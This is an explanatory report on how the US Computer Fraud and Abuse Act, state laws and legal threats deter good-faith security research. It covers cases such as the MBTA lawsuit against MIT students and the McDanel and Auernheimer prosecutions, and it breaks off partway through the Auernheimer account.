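# How hacking laws and intrusion-software export controls deter defensive security research

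## What security research involves and how hacking law reaches it

Security research is the search for flaws in software, hardware and online services. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the operator did not intend to allow, and an exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. Criminals and spies look for vulnerabilities to use them, while good-faith security researchers look for them to get them fixed and try not to harm anyone in the process. Some of these researchers do this for a living at universities or testing firms, and others are hobbyists or customers who noticed something odd.

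Security researchers often use the same methods as attackers, which is the source of their legal trouble. Most hacking laws depend on whether a person had permission to use a computer, not on why they used it. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), carries prison terms and lets private parties sue. Export rules became a second concern in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, added "intrusion software" to their lists. The change extended export rules to some of the tools and knowledge that researchers share. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful or useful work because they fear legal consequences, whether or not a court would have punished them.

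### From a suspicion to a published flaw

A security research project usually begins with probing a product for flaws. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, spent a couple of years testing internet-connected consumer products. Its staff took mobile apps apart to read their code, watched the traffic between devices and servers, and filled in forms with values they hoped would break the app, according to New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* (2021).

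An odd response to probing may mean nothing, so the researcher tests it by writing a proof of concept, an exploit that goes just far enough to show that a flaw is real. This step makes a report credible, but it is also the one most likely to involve data or functions that the researcher has no permission to use.

Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher then reports the flaw privately to the vendor and withholds the details from the public until a fix exists or an agreed delay has run out. During that time, the vendor's staff must check the report, reproduce the flaw so that they can later test the repair, write a patch, and get it onto customers' machines.

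Publication comes last, and its timing matters because software makers reuse one another's code. A popular code library may be part of thousands of products, all of which share its weaknesses. Attackers routinely scan the internet for systems that run software with a known flaw, so publishing too early exposes users of those products to attack. But if the flaw is never published, other makers and users of the same code won't know that they need to update.

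The Peloton case followed this practice as intended. On 20 January 2021, Pen Test Partners, a British team, privately told Peloton, which makes internet-connected exercise bikes, that its servers were leaking information. The flaws exposed the data of millions of exercise-class participants. The team published its account in May, after Peloton had fixed them.

### One's own device and someone else's server

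The legal risk of security research depends more on whose device is tested than on how sophisticated the test is. In *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, Park and Albert (2024) advise that testing only one's own devices generally does not violate the CFAA, since owners need nobody else's permission. But copying or altering the software may still raise copyright questions, bypassing a technical lock may breach section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and the terms of service may forbid testing altogether.

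Researchers need the owner's permission, preferably in writing, to test someone else's machine. Park and Albert give the example of a home alarm system in a friend's house. With the friend's clear consent, the researcher can examine the boxes on the wall and the local network, but a test that goes beyond that network may reach hardware whose owner has not consented.

Many modern products fall on both sides of this line. Someone who buys a connected bike or alarm owns the device, but the account data and much of the service are on the vendor's computers. The Peloton leaks were on the company's servers, so a researcher could not have confirmed them by testing only a purchased bike. A live server also holds other people's information and continues to serve customers during a test. *The Cyber*, a 2017 white paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group that favors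 legal reform, treats experiments on live systems with bystanders who never consented as one of the ethical questions that security researchers themselves have not settled.

### The provisions that matter

Congress passed the first version of the law in 1984 and overhauled it in 1986. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for Congress, lists seven categories of prohibited conduct. Two of them concern researchers most.

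The broader provision is subsection (a)(2). As reproduced in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. One branch covers information of any kind from any "protected computer", a term that includes every computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. Courts have read this to mean any computer connected to the internet, which includes phones and fitness trackers.

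The Act does not define "without authorization". It defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain or alter", which leaves open what the user is entitled to. The 1984 wording expressly covered people who used permitted access for purposes outside their permission. Congress replaced that wording in 1986, and courts disagreed about whether an improper purpose alone exceeded authorized access until the Supreme Court held in 2021 that it does not.

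Subsection (a)(5) covers damage. Its first and most serious offense is knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorization. Two lesser offenses cover a person who intentionally accesses such a computer without authorization and then recklessly damages it, or unintentionally causes both damage and loss. Under the Act, damage occurs when data, programs or systems lose some of their integrity or availability. Merely reading a file impairs neither. A proof of concept that runs commands on somebody else's server carries more legal risk, because Berris notes that at least one court has found damage where a computer no longer responded only to its owner's commands.

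Private parties can sue under subsection (g) if they have suffered damage or loss from a violation and one of five further factors is present. Plaintiffs usually rely on the factor that requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss covers any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage. A successful plaintiff can win compensation and a court order stopping the violation. The same subsection bars suits under the Act over the negligent design of hardware or software, so customers cannot use the Act to sue a company whose careless code exposed their data.

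These parts arrived over more than two decades, as the amendment notes in govinfo record:

| Part of the Act | When Congress added or widened it |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to obtain information, (a)(2) | 1984, for financial records; 1996, for any information from any protected computer; 2008, without the earlier need for an interstate or foreign communication |
| Definition of "exceeds authorized access" | 1986 |
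| Damage to computers, (a)(5) | 1986; 1994 for transmitted code and commands; rewritten in 1996 |
| "Protected computer" | 1996; 2001 for computers abroad that affect US commerce or communication; 2008 for computers merely "affecting" commerce |
| Private lawsuits, (g) | 1994 |
| $5,000 loss | 1996, inside the definition of damage; 2001, as a separate factor for private suits |

The law's only exemption, which Congress wrote in 1986, protects lawful investigative, protective and intelligence work by American police and intelligence agencies.

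### A changed account number

Suppose a woman logs in to her electricity supplier's website to read her bill. The page's web address ends in her account number. She changes the last digit and sees a stranger's name, address and payment history. To check whether this is a fluke, she tries two more numbers and sees two more strangers' details. She stops there, keeps no copies, and writes to the company that evening, asking for nothing in return.

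Most elements of subsection (a)(2) are easy for a prosecutor to prove. The company's server is a protected computer because it is on the internet. The researcher obtained information even if she downloaded nothing, because courts treat merely observing information as obtaining it, and one record would have been enough instead of three. Pfefferkorn (2022) points out in *Shooting the Messenger* that the provision requires neither harm to the computer nor the threat of it.

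Intent is nearly as easy to prove. A prosecutor must show that the researcher's access was intentional rather than accidental. The first changed digit could conceivably have been a typing error, but the second and third could not, because by then she knew what the page would show and that the company had not meant it for her. Any competent vendor would want the flaw confirmed before acting on a report, yet her effort to confirm it is the best evidence against her.

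Whether she broke the law then depends on whether her access was authorized, and lawyers can argue either way. Her side would argue that she broke no password and bypassed no barrier, since the server ran no check and the company's own software sent the page on request. She could cite *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court held that access "without authorization" means bypassing generally applicable access rules, such as a username and password requirement, and that the concept does not apply to websites open to the public.

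The company would answer that its billing pages were never open to the public, because customers must log in and know that their login covers only their own accounts. It could also cite *Vox Marketing Group v. Prodigy Promos* (2021), in which a federal district court in Utah considered pages that had no password but could be reached by guessing their addresses. As Berris summarizes the ruling, a reasonable jury could find access without authorization if the visitor believed, from the obviously sensitive content, that the owner had intended to require a password. The ruling does not make guessing an address a crime in every case, but it means a defendant may have to go to trial. Park and Albert likewise warn that using unlisted links, or servers misconfigured to accept commands from anyone, has led to liability, though engineers might call both public. Their rule of thumb, which does not bind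 judges, is that the Act is less likely to apply the easier a server is to find and use without special tools or knowledge. This favors the customer, since editing a web address takes no tools and hardly any knowledge.

The customer's motive is not part of the offense. A federal appeals court has held that prosecutors need to show only that the defendant meant to gain unauthorized access, not fraud or any particular use of the information. Motive does affect the penalty. A first offense under (a)(2) carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted in furtherance of another crime or a civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. The customer wanted no money, but a tester hoping for a bug bounty, the reward that some companies pay for reports of security flaws, would be at greater risk of the longer sentence.

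Subsection (a)(5) does not fit her conduct, since she altered nothing and the site kept running. If she had changed a stranger's mailing address to see whether the flaw also allowed that, she would have deliberately impaired the integrity of data.

A private suit requires both a violation and at least $5,000 in loss. The company's engineers will have to search the logs, work out who else used the flaw, repair the page and test the repair. At an assumed $100 an hour, fifty hours of work reaches the threshold. Courts disagree on how much of this work counts as loss. The Ninth Circuit confines loss to harms caused by the intrusion itself, while the Fourth Circuit has called the definition "broadly worded". Pfefferkorn argues that the cost of fixing a reported flaw counts even in the stricter courts. She borrows a comparison with a person who walks through a doorway that has no lock, tells the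 owner, and then has to pay for the lock. If she is right, a vendor can try to bill an outsider who reports a flaw for a repair that would have been an ordinary business expense had the vendor found the flaw itself.

### How the law deters without convictions

The Center for Democracy & Technology, which criticizes the Act's wording, says prosecutions of security researchers for their research are extremely rare. It also reports from its first interviews with researchers that legal risk under the Act influences what they choose to do. The Act can have this effect even when prosecutions are rare, because most of what a researcher stands to lose does not depend on a conviction.

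The Act's terms are vague. If the electricity customer had asked a lawyer beforehand whether trying two more account numbers would be lawful, an honest lawyer would have had to say that it depends on the court. At a university or company, that answer often decides whether a project goes ahead, since the institution's lawyers may have a say. Park and Albert observe that institutions tend to avoid risk even where a research practice is common, probably lawful and unlikely to bring a suit, and that their lawyers often know little about security research. The case law offers limited help because most published rulings on the Act come from civil suits, many of them between businesses. Courts give the words the same meaning in criminal cases, so a dispute over copied marketing pages or scraped profiles can determine what a security researcher may lawfully do.

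Severe penalties make even a small chance of prosecution a stronger deterrent. The Center objects that the Act's offenses overlap and that prosecutors can sometimes turn a misdemeanor into a felony by alleging that the same conduct also broke a state computer-crime law. All fifty states have such a law. A researcher charged with several offenses for the same work has a strong reason to plead guilty to one of them, and the risk of such charges is an even stronger reason not to start the work.

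Even a defendant who wins has paid for a lawyer and lost months to the case. Researchers usually gain little from reporting a flaw, perhaps a publication or a modest reward, while the benefits go mostly to the vendor and its customers. Even a slight chance of a lawsuit can therefore outweigh what the researcher gains. For this reason, Pfefferkorn proposes amendments aimed at legal threats rather than verdicts. Repair costs alone would no longer satisfy the $5,000 threshold, and plaintiffs who fell short of it could have to pay the other side's legal fees.

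Private parties matter most here because they can send a letter threatening legal action without a prosecutor's agreement. Park and Albert report that vendors seldom go to the expense of suing, but that some consider a suit worthwhile even if they expect to lose, because it might discourage other researchers. Companies with mature security programs make fewer threats, having learned that threats discourage future reports. Large organizations without much security expertise are more likely to make them. A letter can also change the recipient's legal position. Some courts have found that a contractual ban together with a demand to stop can show a lack of authorization where the ban alone would not, though the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ* that such a letter did not make it unauthorized to access pages open to everyone.

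Nobody knows how many projects end because of legal threat letters, since a researcher who gives in leaves no court record. New America reports that worries about the CFAA and section 1201 limited which products the Open Technology Institute tested and which findings it published, partly because many terms of service threatened legal action or referral to the police. The institute was arguing for exemptions when it disclosed this. It did not name the products, so an outsider cannot judge what consumers lost. But its account is direct testimony of a chilling effect, from an organization with better access to legal advice than most hobbyists have.

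### The case for a broad law

An operator cannot tell a user's motives from its logs. The electricity company's records for that evening show one logged-in account requesting three other customers' bills, and a thief who meant to copy the whole database would begin with the same three requests. The company has to treat the first few minutes of either event as an attack and pay for the response either way. Berris quotes the Justice Department's position that almost any intrusion into a government network puts its confidentiality and integrity in doubt and often requires substantial work to restore confidence in it. The department was writing about federal systems, but a hospital or a bank is in much the same position.

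The people whose records she read also have an interest, since none of them agreed to let a stranger see their payment history, even a well-meaning one. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepts this and describes the Act as an important privacy protection as well as a law against trespass and fraud. A defense based on good motives would also be open to anyone caught halfway through a theft, who could claim to have been about to report the flaw. Pfefferkorn, who wants the law changed, sees the same difficulty in the usual proposals for a safe harbor, a rule that shields research meeting stated conditions, because honest researchers will break elaborate conditions by mistake and dishonest ones will use loose conditions as cover.

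These are good reasons for letting operators block a tester, investigate and call the police while they do not know who is on their system, but weaker reasons for liability after the tester has reported the hole. By then the company has a name and an explanation it can check against its logs, and it knows about a hole that someone malicious might already have found. It may still need to make sure that the tester kept no copies, and if a careless test deleted files or stopped a service, the victim has a real claim. But reporting does not change the elements of the offense for the customer who read three bills and wrote to the company the same evening, and the company can choose whether to thank her or send a lawyer's letter.

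## The Boston subway case and other lawsuits and threats over published flaws

In August 2008 the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway, sued three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) two days before they were due to give a talk about flaws in its fare tickets. A federal judge ordered them not to reveal anything that would help people attack the fare system, and ten days later a second judge ended the order. Unlike the electricity customer, who got into trouble for testing a website, the students also faced the question of whether describing a flaw to an audience could itself violate the CFAA.

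### What the students found

Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan, Alessandro Chiesa and a fourth student began the work in spring 2008 as a final project for a course taught by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest. For fares, the MBTA sold the CharlieTicket, which has a magnetic stripe, and the CharlieCard, which has a radio chip.

The CharlieTicket was vulnerable because it stored its own balance. Anyone with an inexpensive magnetic-stripe writer could raise that balance to as much as $655.36, according to The Tech's *MBTA Sues Three Students to Stop Speech on Subway Vulnerabilities* (2008). The ticket probably stores its value as a sixteen-bit number of cents, since 65,536 is two to the sixteenth power. The main obstacle for a forger was the checksum, a number calculated from the other data on the stripe. If someone changes the balance without recalculating the checksum, the mismatch reveals the forgery.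 The students worked out how to calculate it, and one of their slides appeared to show a $1.25 ticket turned into a $100 one.

The students got less far with the CharlieCard. Other researchers had already published weaknesses in its type of chip, and the students wrote software to crack the card's encryption keys and to copy a card whose key they knew. They advertised that they would "completely break" the card. On August 12, Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa still claimed in *Defendants Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa's Response to Plaintiff's Motion to Modify Terms* (2008) to have confirmed that an attacker could modify the card. A week later, their lawyer told the judge that they had only theoretical information about it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on August 19, 2008* (2008). The MBTA agreed that only the ticket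 was compromised.

The students' report to the MBTA also recommended an auditing system to detect forged tickets, a central record of each card's current value, and better physical security in stations (Baxter and Bray, 2008, *MIT students' report makes security recommendations to T*).

### The lawsuit

Anderson had submitted the talk to Defcon, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, on May 15, but the students did not ask Rivest to put them in touch with the MBTA until late July. Before he reached anyone, a vendor noticed the conference program and alerted the agency. On August 4 a transit police detective, accompanied by an FBI agent, met Rivest, two of the students and an MIT lawyer. The detective asked for a written summary of the weaknesses and how to fix them, and the students promised one within two weeks. Anderson said they left believing the matter was settled.

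The MBTA sued on Friday, August 8. It later told the court that it had asked for the slides many times and that the students had withheld them. But the detective said in a declaration that the only document he had requested was the summary, and the students' lawyers said that nobody else from the MBTA had spoken to them before the suit. The students delivered the summary that Friday evening, ten days before it was due. After learning of the suit, their lawyers held back the slides to review them, then sent them at 4:38 the next morning.

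The MBTA's *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* asked the court to make the students keep technical details secret and to bar them from saying publicly that anyone had compromised the security of the fare system. Judge Douglas Woodlock, on emergency duty that Saturday, granted the first request but refused the second because he considered the subject open to fair comment. Woodlock's *Temporary Restraining Order* (2008) barred the students for ten days from providing any information or code that would "assist another in any material way" to attack the system.

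Woodlock said he would not edit the presentation and that the students could give it if they obeyed the order. Jennifer Granick represented them for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. She objected that they could not know which of their remarks a clever listener could use, and that a wrong guess could put them in contempt of court. Woodlock replied that people who had advertised free subway rides for life could presumably understand the order. The judge had not banned the talk, but the students canceled it on the EFF's advice because the order was vague and the penalty for violating it was serious. Brenno de Winter, a Dutch journalist, gave a talk titled *Ticket to Trouble* in their place, according to Chiesa's page *MBTA v. Anderson, et al*.

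### Whether a talk is a "transmission"

The MBTA relied on the part of the CFAA's damage provision that covers harmful transmissions of information or code. Granick said she could not tell what transmission the agency meant. Woodlock answered, "It's the talk, right now it's the talk tomorrow" (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008*, 2008).

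Woodlock reasoned that the provision covers a talk because it lists "information" alongside code, and a talk conveys information. He also considered a fare system damaged if it can no longer collect fares reliably. The MBTA had shown no loss so far, but Woodlock held that it did not need to, because an injunction is meant to prevent losses. He found that losses would exceed the $5,000 threshold if the wrong people obtained the method.

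The students' advertising hurt them badly. They had promised free subway rides for life and written on a slide that the material was very illegal. Woodlock said that if a listener went on to forge tickets, he would consider the students to have aided and abetted the crime.

The MBTA's *Plaintiff's Opposition to Cross Motion for Reconsideration* (2008) defended this reading by citing a dictionary that gives "to communicate" as one meaning of "transmit". It also compared the students to someone who emails a virus, and their audience to the recipient, who sets off the damage by opening the attachment. The analogy is weak because the unsuspecting recipient runs the sender's own code, while a listener who forges a ticket has decided to commit a crime.

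The students replied that the comma before "to a protected computer" makes the phrase apply to the transmission as well as the damage, so the offender must send something to a computer. They also pointed to another part of the Act, on classified information, which punishes anyone who "communicates, delivers, transmits" secrets to a person not entitled to receive them. Congress evidently knew how to restrict what people tell one another but had not used those words in the damage provision. They added that the Justice Department had accepted the narrower reading in the McDanel prosecution.

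*A legal setback for Charlie* (Silverglate, 2008) recounts that Judge George O'Toole, who was assigned the case, first kept the order in force. On August 19 he sided with the students. He accepted the argument about the comma and noted that "information" appears in the statute beside technical terms such as "code" and "command", which suggests something sent to a machine. The legislative history, though thin, pointed to viruses and worms. He also doubted that the MBTA could show a loss of $5,000, because nobody knew how many people in the audience would forge tickets. He refused the five-month injunction that the agency wanted and dissolved the existing order immediately, three days before it would have expired by his count.

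The ruling gives researchers limited protection. O'Toole said he was not settling the meaning of the provision for good, and one trial judge's view does not bind other courts. He expressly left aside the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech because he could decide the matter on the statute alone.

O'Toole also ruled only on the talk, not on the testing behind it. MBTA staff had taken a serial number from a photograph in the slides, traced it to several linked tickets, and concluded that people had used them to ride without paying. Anderson said, "we never rode the T for free." O'Toole said any free rides might have broken state law but could not support this order. He did not decide whether reading and rewriting a ticket counts as unauthorized access, the question that worries most people who test systems they do not own.

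### What was already public

The slides had already been circulating for two days when Woodlock signed the order. According to the MBTA's own timeline, Defcon attendees received them on Thursday, August 7, the day before the MBTA sued. The slides showed that the ticket had a checksum, but the students had left out how to calculate it.

The students had written more in their confidential report to the MBTA. The agency had gone to court to keep the method secret, but its lawyers filed that report without sealing it. The public could read it from 2:00 on Saturday afternoon, half an hour after the order took effect. Cindy Cohn, another EFF lawyer, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts that the report contained what a forger would need and that the students had never meant to publish it. The Tech also judged that the documents were enough to repeat the attack.

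On Monday the MBTA asked the court to limit the order to non-public material, and it later rated the slides and the report as having little or no sensitivity. It argued that the students must be hiding something more important, in part because Rivest had given their class paper an A and was unlikely to have given that grade to the work the agency had seen. The students refused to hand over the paper or their software. They had told Defcon that they would release code, so unpublished material may have existed, but the MBTA was asking the court to prohibit speech on the basis of documents that neither it nor the judge had read.

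The order also kept the students from defending their work in detail. The MBTA's general manager told the *Boston Globe* that his agency had been able to dismiss or deal with earlier claims against its cards and that he expected the same this time. The agency's lawyers suggested in court that the whole thing might be a prank. Anderson and colleagues complained that the students could not answer with details without risking contempt. The students then gave the MBTA a 30-page analysis under seal, and on August 19 the agency's lawyer told O'Toole that the threat was real and not a prank.

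The MBTA had a fair complaint about timing. The students had been preparing the talk since at least May and gave the agency less than two weeks' notice. One security expert told The Tech that researchers usually allow at least a month, and longer for hardware, which is harder to repair. The agency's vendors thought they needed five months. Dan Kaminsky, a researcher who had recently found a serious flaw in the internet's domain name system, thought both sides had behaved badly and that the MBTA should simply have asked for more time. His criticism of the agency is persuasive because the students had already done the one thing its detective asked of them, though nobody can say whether they would have agreed to wait five months.

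The MBTA dropped the suit in October, according to Hackaday's *MBTA Drops Lawsuit Against MIT Subway Hackers*. In December, EFF (2008) announced that the students and the agency would work together on inexpensive improvements to the fare system. Few people who find a flaw can count on the free legal help the students had. Their lawyers came from the EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and a commercial firm, and some worked through the first night to prepare for the hearing.

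### Volkswagen, Missouri and Columbus

Companies and officials can go after a researcher without using the CFAA. disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of security research, describes three such cases in its archive, *Research Threats*.

In 2013 the High Court in London issued an injunction against Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, who had found flaws that let an attacker start Volkswagen luxury cars. His paper appeared two years later. Volkswagen thus won a much longer delay than the MBTA, which got ten days after O'Toole refused the five months it wanted. Two years might be reasonable if a manufacturer has to replace parts in cars already on the road, but the archive does not record what Volkswagen did with the time. Meanwhile, the cars' owners did not have the details of a weakness that thieves could have discovered themselves.

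In October 2021, Missouri's education department learned that one of its websites was exposing teachers' personal information, a flaw found by Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*. The newspaper held its story until the department had time to protect the data. Governor Mike Parson responded at a press conference, saying that someone had accessed the records of at least three educators and that the incident could cost the state $50 million. He called in the Cole County prosecutor and the state highway patrol's forensics unit.

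Missouri's law against tampering with computer data is in one respect even easier to break than the CFAA, because it covers anyone who accesses a computer without authorization and "intentionally examines information about another person". The archive's editors argue that this could make it a misdemeanor to press the key that displays a web page's source code, a feature built into ordinary browsers. Like the electricity customer, Renaud was in trouble over three records and had reported the problem to the people who could fix it.

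The prosecutor decided not to bring a case, and Renaud released a statement in February 2022. He called the four months of waiting one of the most difficult periods of his nearly 20-year career. He said that the governor had accused him on television of being a hacker and that a political action committee had used the affair in attack ads.

Connor Goodwolf had not tested anyone's system at all. In July 2024 the Rhysida ransomware group, a criminal gang, broke into the computers of Columbus, Ohio, and demanded nearly $2 million for 6.5 terabytes of stolen data. Goodwolf, who lived in the city, examined the data on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers do not reach. He told a local television station that it appeared to include driver's license details and prosecution records about victims and suspects. The city then obtained a restraining order that stopped him from discussing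 the stolen material further. It sued him for damages for criminal acts, invasion of privacy, negligence and conversion, which means treating someone else's property as one's own. (The MBTA had accused the students of conversion too, over the alleged free rides.)

Columbus had good reason to keep crime victims' names from spreading, and a researcher who shares such files can do real harm. But the order against Goodwolf did nothing about the gang's copy, and it silenced someone who was telling residents whether the breach affected them. The city initially sought $25,000, with the total to be set at trial. The archive's account of the suit ends with a final pretrial conference planned for September 18, 2025, and doesn't include an outcome.

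Amending the CFAA would not solve the problem on its own. A narrower federal act would not have helped a professor in an English court, a reporter facing a state misdemeanor, or a resident sued for negligence.

### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

A company can alarm researchers without suing anyone. In May 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows vulnerabilities with proof-of-concept exploit code. Microsoft objected that the researcher had not followed its coordinated disclosure process. In a public statement, the company mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with law enforcement against people who facilitate cybercrime.

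Members of the security community took this as a threat against the researcher. Microsoft later clarified that it did not intend to take legal action solely over legitimate security research. *Research Threats* lists the episode under May 29 and mentions no lawsuit or charge.

Microsoft had a stronger complaint than the MBTA did, because Nightmare Eclipse released exploit code when users had no patch to install, while the MIT students withheld the one calculation that a forger needed. Still, Microsoft's clarification does little to reassure the next researcher in a dispute with the company. It covers only "legitimate" research, and Microsoft had just criticized Nightmare Eclipse for going outside its process. A researcher who gives up on a slow vendor and publishes would have to guess whether the company will consider the research legitimate.

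### The range of threats in the disclose.io archive

The archive listed 75 confirmed incidents as of July 6, 2026. Transit operators appear repeatedly. Agencies or their contractors in Melbourne, Christchurch and Budapest all involved the police after someone exposed flaws in their systems. In 2011, the Dutch government took legal action against De Winter, who had filled the students' slot at Defcon, for reporting on weaknesses in the country's transit card.

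Security companies have also taken or threatened legal action over the disclosure of flaws. In 2015, FireEye obtained an injunction from a Hamburg court that blocked the release of some details of flaws in its products. Keeper, which makes a password manager, warned the Dutch firm Fox-IT of legal action in 2013 and sued the journalist Dan Goodin in 2017 over an article about another flaw.

The methods used against researchers vary. Vendors sent cease-and-desist letters and filed copyright claims to remove videos. Police searched homes in countries including Germany and Malta. A conference canceled a talk on Xerox printers an hour before it was due to start because Xerox threatened legal action. The speaker gave the talk some weeks later. Chase Bank closed the credit card of a man who had shown its staff how to create unlimited reward points.

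Several organizations backed down once their threats became public. The phone-software company Carrier IQ and the Australian pension fund First State Super both did so in 2011 after bad publicity, and in 2021 the German political party CDU withdrew a criminal complaint against Lilith Wittmann and apologized. The archive probably overstates how often threats fail, because its editors mostly learn of threats that somebody has publicized, and publicity made these organizations retreat. Some researchers in the archive still gave way, including Gianni Gnesa, who withdrew a 2015 talk on surveillance cameras after one of three vendors threatened him.

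The total of 75 also calls for caution. Advocates compile the list and invite readers to add to it, and their writing is partisan, with frequent references to the "good guy". They list the Missouri affair twice, once for the governor's accusation and once for its end. They also include a 2010 talk that the speakers withdrew under commercial rather than legal pressure, because their employer stood to lose a client.

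The archive also doesn't show how likely a researcher is to face a threat, because nobody has counted the people who reported flaws over the same years without being threatened. A year with many entries may have had more threats, or journalists may just have covered more of them.

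## The McDanel and Auernheimer prosecutions

Federal prosecutors won prison sentences under the CFAA against Bret McDanel and Andrew Auernheimer, whereas most people in the disclose.io archive faced a company or a public agency. McDanel had warned a messaging company's customers about a real flaw in its service. Auernheimer had helped collect 114,000 email addresses through a hole in an AT&T website and given them to a reporter. Appeals courts later threw out both convictions, but on grounds that gave other researchers little to rely on.

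### A warning to 5,600 customers

Bret McDanel headed security at Tornado Development, a company near Los Angeles whose website let customers read their email and pick up voicemail and faxes. Sprigman (2003) explains in *The Federal Government's Strange Cyber-Defamation Case Against Bret McDanel* that the site put each user's login credentials in the page's web address, where anyone glancing at the screen could copy them. Worse, when the user moved on to another website, that site's routine visitor log could capture the credentials, and anyone who could read the log could open the user's account.

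McDanel complained about the flaw while he worked at Tornado. He left in 2000 and discovered eight months later that the company had never fixed it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Admits Convicted Man Is No Hacker* (2003) reports that he learned Tornado had no plans to fix it and told his old colleagues that he would act on his own. Between August 31 and September 5, using the name "Secret Squirrel", he emailed about 5,600 customers and directed them to a web page with the details. Tornado shut down its system, tried to delete the messages from customers' accounts, and eventually repaired the flaw.

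McDanel published before there was a fix, but he had first reported the flaw about a year before the emails, according to Radcliff's *Jailbird appeals in bug disclosure case*. His web page told thieves as well as customers how the flaw worked, but Tornado had shown no sign of telling its customers that strangers could read their mail.

### How a true warning became "damage"

Prosecutors charged McDanel under the harmful-transmission provision that the MBTA later used against the MIT students in 2008. Damage under the Act can be to a system's integrity or availability, and prosecutors argued that McDanel had caused both kinds.

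On integrity, the prosecutors argued that the emails told outsiders how to get into customers' accounts, and that a system is less sound once outsiders know this. *Opening Brief in McDanel Filed* (2003), a notice from Stanford CIS, the law center whose clinic handled McDanel's appeal, adds that the prosecution counted the work of answering worried customers and improving security as part of the harm.

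This theory is weak because the credentials were leaking before McDanel wrote to anyone, and his emails changed nothing on Tornado's servers. If describing a flaw impairs a system, every security advisory does damage, and a clear and accurate one does more than a vague one. Sprigman argues that the actual harm was to Tornado's reputation. Defamation law covers that kind of harm, and it does not impose liability for true statements. Prosecutors accepted that the flaw existed, although they said McDanel had exaggerated it.

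On availability, prosecutors said the emails had overloaded Tornado's servers. McDanel had sent them in short bursts of more than six a second. Overloading a server is a more conventional charge, since deliberately flooding one can be a crime whatever the messages contain. But the defense said the system went down because Tornado took it offline to make repairs. Sprigman cites a California case in which a man sent six emails, each to as many as 35,000 Intel employees, and the state's supreme court found no evidence of harm to Intel's servers. He concedes that a very badly designed system might have struggled with 5,600 messages. Sprigman was a fellow at the Stanford center but took no part in McDanel's defense.

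Judge Lourdes Baird heard the case without a jury and convicted McDanel in 2002. He served 16 months, all before and during the trial, according to the Los Angeles Times. His bail terms forbade unauthorized computer use, and the authorities took him back into custody after he used a computer to look for work. Investigators had also seized his fiancée's computers, which forced her to shut down. After his release he needed permission to use a computer in any job, and the only work he had found by October 2003 was teaching skiing for $80 a week.

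### The government's admission of error

Jennifer Granick, who later defended the MIT students, filed the appeal from Stanford in July 2003. She argued that reporting a flaw does not impair a system's integrity and that the First Amendment protects such warnings. She also objected that the judge had thrown out an expert's testimony that the emails caused no outage, and that the court had heard evidence that McDanel once broke into another employer's system in a dispute over unpaid wages.

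On October 14, 2003, prosecutors asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse McDanel's conviction, which they had never filed a defense of. They conceded that releasing information about the flaw "did not by itself cause" an impairment of the system's integrity. In their brief, quoted by the ABA Journal, they said they had originally considered the charge "a proper, good-faith construction of the statute". A spokesman for the prosecutors' office could not recall a similar request in his seven years there. The Ninth Circuit then reversed the conviction and sent the case back to the trial court, according to Stanford CIS's *McDanel Decision* (2004).

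Simpson (2003), in *Feds admit error in hacking conviction*, relayed a news report that a reversal would remove a precedent that could stifle the work of many security experts. The reversal did remove that precedent, but a prosecutor's concession does not bind a private company or a judge in another case. The words "by itself" also left room to charge someone whose disclosure came with other conduct. In 2008, Judge Woodlock accepted the MBTA's reading of the same provision despite the concession.

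### How AT&T's server gave out email addresses

Auernheimer's case began with a convenience for owners of the first iPad. Judge Chagares (2014), in *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer*, sets out facts that neither side disputed. People who bought the cellular version of the iPad in 2010 had to register with AT&T on its website, where their email address served as their user name. To save them typing, AT&T programmed the login to work like this:

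1. The customer's iPad opened AT&T's general login page.
2. AT&T's server looked for the iPad's ICC-ID, a number of 19 or 20 digits that identifies the SIM card connecting it to the cellular network.
3. If the number belonged to a registered customer, the server sent the browser on to a new web address that contained the number.
4. The server used the number in that address to find the customer's email address and filled it in on the login page, so the customer had to type only a password.

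Daniel Spitler found the weakness while trying to use AT&T's $30 unlimited data plan on a device other than an iPad. He did not own an iPad but had bought an iPad SIM card for this purpose. To learn how to register the card, he downloaded and decrypted the iPad's operating system and read its code, where he found AT&T's registration address and its slot for an ICC-ID.

AT&T's server accepted only browsers that identified themselves as iPad browsers, so Spitler changed the label his browser sent. The login page then appeared with his email address filled in. He changed one digit of the ICC-ID in the web address and got a stranger's email address, then tried a few more numbers by hand and got more addresses. So far, he had done much the same as the customer who changed account numbers on her electricity bill.

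Spitler then wrote a program, the "account slurper", that kept requesting the page with a different number each time and saved every email address that came back. Auernheimer, whom he knew only from online chat rooms, helped him improve it. Between June 5 and June 8, 2010, the program collected 114,000 addresses. It never got past the password, so it did not open anyone's account.

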